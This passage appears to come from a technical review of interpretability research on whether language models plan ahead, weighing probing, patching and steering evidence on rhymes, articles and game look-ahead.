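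This error would reverse the conclusion. The paper infers that most of the information comes from the last position because the estimate, about 0.3, was well below the figure for all sixteen positions. But if the sixteen positions together score 0.9, an estimate of 0.3 means the fifteen earlier positions score 0.6 without the last one. The last position might still score 0.9 by itself, since it can hold the same information as the earlier ones, but only a measurement of I(B; C) would show that. The chain rule is also only approximate here, because the code for a block of sixteen positions differs from the combined codes for its two parts. None of this affects the direct finding that recent blocks are more informative, or the results on grammar and paths.

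The other formula gives the error of the counting estimate, but its sign is wrong, so the printed correction adds the error a second time instead of removing it. With 256 codes for the prompt and 512 for a short path, the error is about 0.094 bits at a million samples. Suppose the true values are 0.76 bits for the alternative and 0.10 for the decoy, a ratio of 7.6. The uncorrected estimates would give a ratio of 4.4 and the wrongly corrected ones 3.3, so the mistake makes branch awareness look weaker than it is.

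It probably changed little. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that their samples are very large. They generated 16 million short-path examples for training alone, and at that sample size the error is only 0.006 bits. They also mostly report the uncorrected estimate, and a different estimator gave almost the same values, which would not have happened if the error were large.

### What a planning reading requires

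For a dependence between present states and later text to indicate planning, four things have to hold:

1. *The state holds future content beyond the prompt features that predict it.* Given the whole prompt, a state never has any information left to add, so "beyond" has to refer to a limited reader. A probe that receives both the state and the obvious features, such as the labels beside node 2, should predict the later text better than a probe of the same kind that receives only the features.
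2. *Later computation reads the content there.* Changing it in that state should change the later text.
3. *The model does not simply recompute it.* A model may store the content and still work it out again from the prompt when the time comes.
4. *The model fits earlier choices to it.* A plan should affect what the model writes on the way to the planned content, as the representation of *accountant* affects the choice of *an*.

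Mutual information bears only on the first condition, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't compare their values with a baseline built from prompt features.

Their accuracy figures are better evidence for the fourth. On short paths, at least two of node 1's neighbours lead to dead ends, so a model that picked its first node without using the goal would fail at least half the time. Accuracies of 92% and 88% therefore show that the first choice takes the goal into account. On long paths, only one neighbour leads to a dead end, so a model that ignored the goal could choose correctly up to two thirds of the time. The model trained on the next token reached 60%, which doesn't show that it looks ahead, but the other model's 85% does.

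Even a goal-directed first choice doesn't require a stored plan. Once the model has written the first node, the graph leaves only one way to complete a short path, and the model can compute it then. A researcher could use this to test the second and third conditions. Reordering the edge list may lead the model to take the other correct path. The researcher could then copy the state at the end of the reordered prompt into a run on the original prompt, but force the model to write the original first node. If the model then writes the second node of the other path, which doesn't connect to the forced node, it is using the stored content. If it writes the second node that does connect, it has either not used the stored content or recomputed the path.

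### Preparation for later tokens, and useful accidents

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model trained only to predict the next token would carry information about later ones. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help it there, because it will be useful at later positions. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help later.

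Pre-caching is possible because of how training assigns credit. Training reduces the sum of the prediction losses at all positions, and later positions attend to earlier states. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and ∇ᵢ for its gradient with respect to the weights as used at position i. The training signal is then

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ

The terms with j greater than i train a position to help later ones, and *myopic training* removes them. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to help later positions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching helps.

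Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct answer is xₙ. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n never helps with the answer there, but it means the model doesn't have to compute ten sines at once at a later position.

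With the switch on 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer had a normalised loss of 0.003 and a myopic one had 1.03. Always predicting zero gives 1.26. With the switch on only 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine, but the ordinary model's loss was still far lower (0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model). Linear probes recovered sin(10xₙ) from the ordinary model's state after the first layer. The probes can't have computed the sine from xₙ, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation.

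For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit from states that nobody trained to be useful later. The third row shows that preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss at the current token by only 0.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

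In the Pythia models, the gap grew with size, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion. This is weaker evidence, because the experiment started with models that had already had ordinary training and trained them further on short passages. Part of the gap may therefore measure how badly myopic training disrupts features that a larger model already uses. Still, the GPT-2 result may not hold for current models, which are far larger and work with much longer texts.

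Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position may also appear at positions where it isn't. They trained a transformer on Othello and estimated how much each part of the training signal contributed to its representation of squares that had no effect on the legal next moves. The 95% confidence intervals were 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching, and −4.69 to 2.74 for the direct benefit to the next prediction, which should be absent for such squares.

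Myopic training as Wu and colleagues used it doesn't remove circuit sharing. A small myopia gap therefore doesn't prove that the features helped at the position where the model computed them. Some of them may be there only because the same weights compute them at other positions, where they are useful.

Planning doesn't correspond to either pre-caching or breadcrumbs. The stored sine only prepares for later computation. It doesn't represent text the model will write, and no earlier output depends on it. The representation of *accountant* helps the model choose *an* as its next token, so even myopic training could produce it. A model can therefore plan even if its myopia gap is small, and a large gap doesn't show that it plans. High mutual information with later states is compatible with all three.

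### Probing for attributes of the coming response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, use probes to make a broader claim. They gave prompts to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and to the base versions of those models, recorded the hidden states before the first response token, and let each model respond with greedy sampling. Probes with one hidden layer then predicted six attributes of the response:

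- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal appears in a story
- which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement is correct

The probes beat chance on all six tasks. Probes trained on one dataset also worked, though less accurately, on a second dataset for the same task, such as a different set of mathematics problems. They had therefore not just memorised one dataset. Within each model family, larger models gave better results. Fine-tuned models asked to estimate the length of their own answers did much worse than the probes, and base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths.

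Dong and colleagues define response planning as the success of such a probe, so under their definition the results do show it. But the results don't meet the first of the four conditions, because much of what the probes predict may follow from the question. A problem with many parts needs many steps, and a request for an essay gets a long answer. This is clearest for correctness, where a probe can predict that a model will get a medical question wrong because the question is hard, even though the model hasn't planned to get it wrong. Random guessing is therefore too weak a baseline. A better one would be a probe trained on the states of a different model that reads the same prompt. If it predicts the first model's response equally well, the information comes from the prompt.

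They also probed for two attributes, the animal and the correctness of the answer, throughout the response. Probe accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, followed by local writing and then a clearer plan. But they reused probes trained on states at the end of the prompt, which would miss the information in the middle of a sentence if it is stored there in a different form, as it may be. Training new probes at each point would separate the two explanations. The rise at the end does not require a plan, since a story that has already mentioned feathers makes *owl* easy to guess.

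The same definition appears in earlier work on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner moves coloured blocks from one arrangement to another. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, which then solved 61% and 63% of the hardest puzzles completely. They trained probes on 400 puzzles that the models had solved, to predict the colours of the blocks in future steps. The probes had some success with the next few steps and less with later ones. The paper's look-ahead planning hypothesis was that a probe can detect future decisions, so this result confirmed it. But each test puzzle had only one optimal solution, so the start and goal arrangements in the prompt determined every future step. The probes may have done worse on later steps only because those steps are harder to work out from the two arrangements.

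Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether these representations influence the response. Their multiple-choice task would be a good way to test this, because the model has to write an explanation before it gives its answer. If a state at the end of the prompt holds a planned answer, replacing it with a state that holds a different option should change both the explanation and the final choice. If only the final choice changes, the model did not fit its explanation to the answer.

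## Judging a planning claim by intervention

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of a plan has two conditions. The representation must cause the later word, which they call forward planning, and it must also cause a lead-up that suits the word, which they call backward planning. Researchers can test both by changing the representation and looking at what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen applied this test to a task from Dong and colleagues, who had used probes to predict which animal would appear in a story. For the test, they gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, probes on the last prompt token predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect) at every layer but the first. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's states, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led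 to a different animal. In every model they patched, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one.

The last token therefore does little to determine the animal, even though a probe can predict the animal from it. The model can still attend to the story's first sentence and choose an animal later. Backward planning is also unlikely here, because a lead-up such as "a small, curious" suits many animals.

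### Short-range planning in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen found better evidence over shorter distances. In one task, the model had to choose between *a* and *an* before a noun that the prompt described but did not name. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 called for *an*. In another, the model had to choose between *is* and *are* before the answer to a subtraction, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The rarer answers, *an* and *is*, separated the models by size:

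| Qwen3 model | Writes *an* when needed | Writes *is* when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4B | Sometimes | Slightly less than half the time |
| 8B | More often than 4B | Always |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Always |

The small models could do the subtraction, since every model wrote the correct number when the researchers supplied the correct verb. But when the small models had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

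To find the representations behind these choices, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates one MLP layer but computes its output from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the end of the prompt and represented the coming noun or number. Setting these features to zero made *an* less likely on prompts that the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made *an* more likely on prompts that it had got wrong, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random active features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the planning features had much effect when the right answer was *a*, probably because models write *a* by default.

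The researchers also tested a simpler explanation, that the vector for *accountant* happens to resemble the vector for *an* and raises its probability directly. They froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, such as those that promote *an*. This is good evidence of backward planning, but only over a distance of one word.

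The planning claim also doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, the models had to choose between *el* and *la*, and none wrote *la* in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Few planning features were active on these prompts, and changing them had little effect.

Couplets require a longer plan. Given 985 first lines, Qwen3-14B rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and activated those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. For the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, and had the model fill it in with the intervention on. The new rhyme was about equally likely after either kind of line, so the intervention did not seem to make the model choose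 earlier words that lead to the new rhyme.

Some features in the larger models represented a specific upcoming word, such as *night*. Activating these features in ordinary stories often made the model write the word. In a few cases, the text also stayed coherent and led up to the word with a phrase such as "in the night". This happened more often in larger models. Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on how strongly the researchers activated them.

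### A general test for planning features

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* proposes two criteria for planning that apply to a target token any distance ahead. First, a sparse autoencoder feature must encode the target, meaning that the target is among the tokens whose logits the feature raises most. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one other token before the target, and must remove the target from the text. If the feature encodes the target but affects it only just before it appears, the paper calls this improvisation. It leaves a case undecided if the target already appears in the prompt or if suppression turns the output into nonsense.

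Gemma-2-2B improvised on the one couplet tested. Features that promoted its rhyme, *habit*, affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. The paper then examined 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved. It classified the model's behavior as planning on 13 tasks and improvisation on 11, and gave neither label to the other 36.

Some of the planning labels are doubtful. One task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and the model's formula contained the factor (n+2). The paper traces the plan for this *2* back to the lowest layer at the word "find" in the prompt. If the prompt asks the model to find the nth tetrahedral number, "find" comes before the name of the number, so the state at "find" can't depend on which kind of number the task asks for or on a formula for it.

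The criteria allow this because a feature can promote *2* without representing a plan to write it, and because removing a token is easy. Many disturbances early in a text would change the next few words and might lead the model away from its original formula. Suppressing a random direction of the same size would show how often this happens, but the criteria don't require that comparison.

Another result is harder to explain as damage from the intervention, because a random disturbance would seldom correct a wrong answer. The base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, got the tetrahedral formula wrong, and some of its features promoted a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote the correct formula.

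The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures were distributed at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planning tasks is about 1 in 80. The paper concludes that instruction tuning refines planning, but the planning tasks may simply be harder. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would distinguish the two explanations.

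### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning over a whole line comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt was the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both *rabbit* and *habit* were active at the newline after the first line, before the model had written anything.

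Maar and colleagues recount that suppressing the *rabbit* features made the model end with other rhymes, such as *habit*, much more often. In one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", the words before the rhyme also changed. Lindsey and colleagues also inserted a direction for *green*, which neither rhymes nor fits the context, and the model wrote *green* in place of a correct rhyme. These results meet both the forward and backward conditions. The interventions also targeted specific words, whereas most later studies changed only the rhyme sound.

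Maar and colleagues object that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which other researchers can't reproduce. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word of the first line. The results therefore show that the newline matters in Haiku, but not how much the rhyme word contributes.

The features come from a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the network's MLP layers. The replacement model for Haiku used a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts what each layer contributes to all later MLP outputs. Hanna and Ameisen used the same circuit-tracing method with a simpler transcoder for each layer. They describe two limits of their version. A transcoder only approximates the MLP outputs, so researchers correct the difference with an error term calculated separately for each prompt. The corrected model matches the network exactly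 only on that prompt, and the features do not explain whatever is in the error term.

Second, the method treats attention patterns as fixed. It can show what an attention head copies but not why the head attends to a particular position. This is a serious gap for rhymes, because the model needs attention to bring the rhyme sound from the first line into the second. An intervention on the original network can also change the attention patterns, so the altered couplets are better evidence of planning than the circuit diagram.

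### Probing and patching the same states

Ma and Rui compared the two kinds of evidence directly in 14 models from three families. They used probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from the model's state at the newline, on average eight tokens earlier. The probes did far better on couplets than on ordinary text, where probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency.

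This signal was stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate the probes were at the newline than at the first token of the second line, using the layer where the difference was greatest. In Gemma-3, the difference grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. All three large models would seem to plan at the newline if judged by probes alone.

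For the patching experiment, they used five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as *fright* and *fear*. They ran one prompt of each pair with a state from the other, sampled 20 completions, and counted how many ended in the other prompt's rhyme. The table gives the percentages when they replaced the states in all layers at one position:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
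|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which patching at the newline clearly worked. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the success rate at the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% interval, 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked well in early layers but became much less effective around layer 30, evidently because the newline position already held the rhyme information by then. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff.

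The high rates at the last word are not evidence of planning. In the lowest layers, patching the state at *fright* with the state at *fear* amounts to changing the input word. Any model that can rhyme should then produce the new rhyme, even if it uses the first line only when it reaches the end of the second. Four of the five successful completions that Ma and Rui print come from patches at the last word in layers 0 to 2.

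To find out how the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. Patching single heads or the top three together had no measurable effect, but patching the top five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. They then changed only the last word's state, recorded what the same five heads passed to the newline, and inserted those outputs into the original run. This produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% they had reached by replacing the whole state.

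The two versions should give similar results, however, because the prompts in each pair differ only in the last word, so replacing that word's state nearly reproduces the other run. With 100 completions, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, and the small number of pairs adds more uncertainty. The gap between 46% and 57% may therefore be noise, and the heads' share of the effect could be closer to three quarters than to 90%. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the interval for this share is wide and extends past 100%. The evidence that these heads matter is stronger than the evidence for their exact share, because patching random heads, or a control set based on the comma, never produced the other rhyme.

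They also checked whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, they replaced the state at the last word with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the other rhyme then almost never appeared. They didn't run these controls at the newline, but a general disturbance there would be unlikely to produce one particular rhyme 63% of the time.

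The design limits what the experiment can show about backward planning. As printed, both prompts in a pair already include the same first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model could not adapt those words to the new rhyme. The experiment tests whether the newline state affects the rhyme, but not whether the model prepares the whole line for it.

Ma and Rui also warn that the state at the newline might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it. Patching there creates a conflict that never arises in normal use. The model can still read *fright* at the last word, but the newline now holds the state for *fear*. The experiment shows which of the two determines the rhyme when they conflict, but in a normal run they agree, and the model might rely on either.

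### Steering in 23 models

Maar and colleagues studied couplets with steering vectors instead of patches. They averaged the states at one position over 85 first lines from one rhyme family, such as *-ight*, and subtracted the average for another family. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the state at that position in new first lines. The study covered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its 20 ordered pairs, drawn from 10 rhyme families, cover a much broader set of rhymes than Ma and Rui's five pairs.

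Steering at the last word worked in all the models, although less well in those that were worst at rhyming. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui repeated their patching experiment with steering and found the same contrast. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had no detectable effect. The results on where the newline matters are therefore consistent across two methods and two sets of couplets.

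Maar and colleagues go further and conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested. They argue that steering at a position could not predictably change a later rhyme unless that position held a forward-planning representation. This doesn't follow for the last word, because steering there may just make *brick* look like a word that rhymes with *pain*, and a model that doesn't plan would also change its rhyme in response.

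The paper's evidence for backward planning is better. The model saw only the second line of each couplet, without its final word, and supplied a new ending. If the line prepares for its rhyme, the model should still often choose a word from the same rhyme family. All the models did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. In one example, steering Gemma2 9B from *-ing* towards *-ight* changed the ending "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

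Hanna and Ameisen found no such preparation in Qwen3, but their test was less sensitive. They kept the intervention on while the model supplied the last word, so the model could produce the new rhyme after almost any line. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so the model could infer it only from the line itself.

Even so, a model could pass the second test without a plan. Steering towards *-ight* may change the subject of the line as well as its sound, because many of the first lines used to build the vector end in words like *light* and *night*. A model that starts writing about light will often end with *light*, whether or not it chose that word in advance. A stricter test would build the vector from lines ending in words like *fight* and *kite*, then check whether the new lines lead up to rhymes with unrelated meanings.

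Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answers take different articles, such as *an eye* and *a heart*. Steering at the question changed both the answers and the balance of *a* and *an* in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen had found that only their larger models used *an* reliably, but a plan can shift the balance between the articles before it is strong enough to override the more common one.

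A small experiment with Gemma3 27B tested whether steering changed a planned answer or only the verb. On one question whose answer was 3, steering made the model write *is* in 93% of cases and *1* in 58%. When the researchers supplied *is* without steering, the model never wrote *1*, so steering must have affected the number in some way other than by changing the verb. But this was a favourable example, and across the test questions steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

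### Whether the newline state works without a patch

Maar and colleagues also blocked attention in Gemma3 27B, which helps address Ma and Rui's doubt about inserted states. When they stopped later positions from attending to either the last word or the newline, the model rhymed badly. When they blocked only one of the two, it still rhymed and prepared its lines well, though it prepared them best with neither blocked.

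The states in this experiment came from the model's own run on the prompt, so the newline state can supply the rhyme without a state inserted from another run. But the model doesn't depend on the newline, because the last word can replace it. If the experiment had blocked only the newline, the model would still have rhymed, wrongly suggesting that the newline plays no part. As with the redundant units in the small networks, only blocking both routes together shows that each can supply the rhyme.

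In Gemma2 9B, a few attention heads carry information from both positions to the second line. Two of the heads attend only to the last word and the newline. In four couplets, giving these heads the outputs they had under steering recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. Maar and colleagues chose points where steering made a large difference, so these figures describe the points where the plan matters most, not the average word.

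### Look-ahead in games

Researchers had found signs of look-ahead outside language before most of this work. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, they detected representations of the best coming moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one player's turn. Bush and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the internal states of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, encode the sequence of box moves that solves the puzzle.

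A chess network chooses only the current move, so a representation of a later move is part of a plan only if it affects that choice. This corresponds to backward planning in text. Reading a later move from the network does not establish this effect, because the board position already limits which later moves are good. A direct test would be to change the representation of the later move and check whether the network's choice of current move changes.

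Such tests are easier in games than in text, because the rules of a game determine which first moves suit a given later move. For a couplet, researchers have to judge whether a line suits its rhyme by having a model complete the line. But the methods used for games cover only a fixed number of moves ahead and rely on probes built for one game, whereas a planned word can be any distance ahead in the text.

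### What a null result at the newline shows

With the first line's last word still visible, replacing all the states at the newline produced the other rhyme in only 1% of completions in Qwen3-32B and 2% in Llama-3.1-70B. The upper ends of the 95% intervals are 5% and 7%, so any effect on these five pairs is small. This rules out the claim that these models choose the rhyme at the newline and then follow that choice regardless of the first line.

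The result doesn't show that the newline state is useless. Patching puts it in conflict with the last word, and the models follow the last word. They might still use the newline state if the last word were unavailable, as Gemma3 27B does. Blocking attention to the last word in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B would settle whether they do.

The models may also choose the rhyme late. Hanna and Ameisen found such a mechanism in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Towards the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Activating these features early made the model produce a rhyme more than two words sooner than usual. A model that works this way doesn't need a plan at the newline and may not have one for most of the line.

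On the other hand, the lines in Maar and colleagues' study suited their rhymes better than chance in every model, including Qwen3-32B. If that fit reflects a plan and not just a shared subject, the plan must be stored somewhere other than the newline. It could be in the state at the last word of the first line, which may hold a choice of rhyme as well as the word itself, or at positions early in the second line.

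Varying the timing could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could let positions in the first half of the second line attend to the states for *fear*, and those in the second half to the states for *fright*. A model that retrieves the rhyme late would write an ordinary line and rhyme with *fright*. A model that plans early would start a line that leads towards a rhyme with *fear*, and might finish it that way. Researchers could then find out which rhyme the opening led towards by removing the second line's last word and having the model complete the line without seeing the first line, as Maar and colleagues did.
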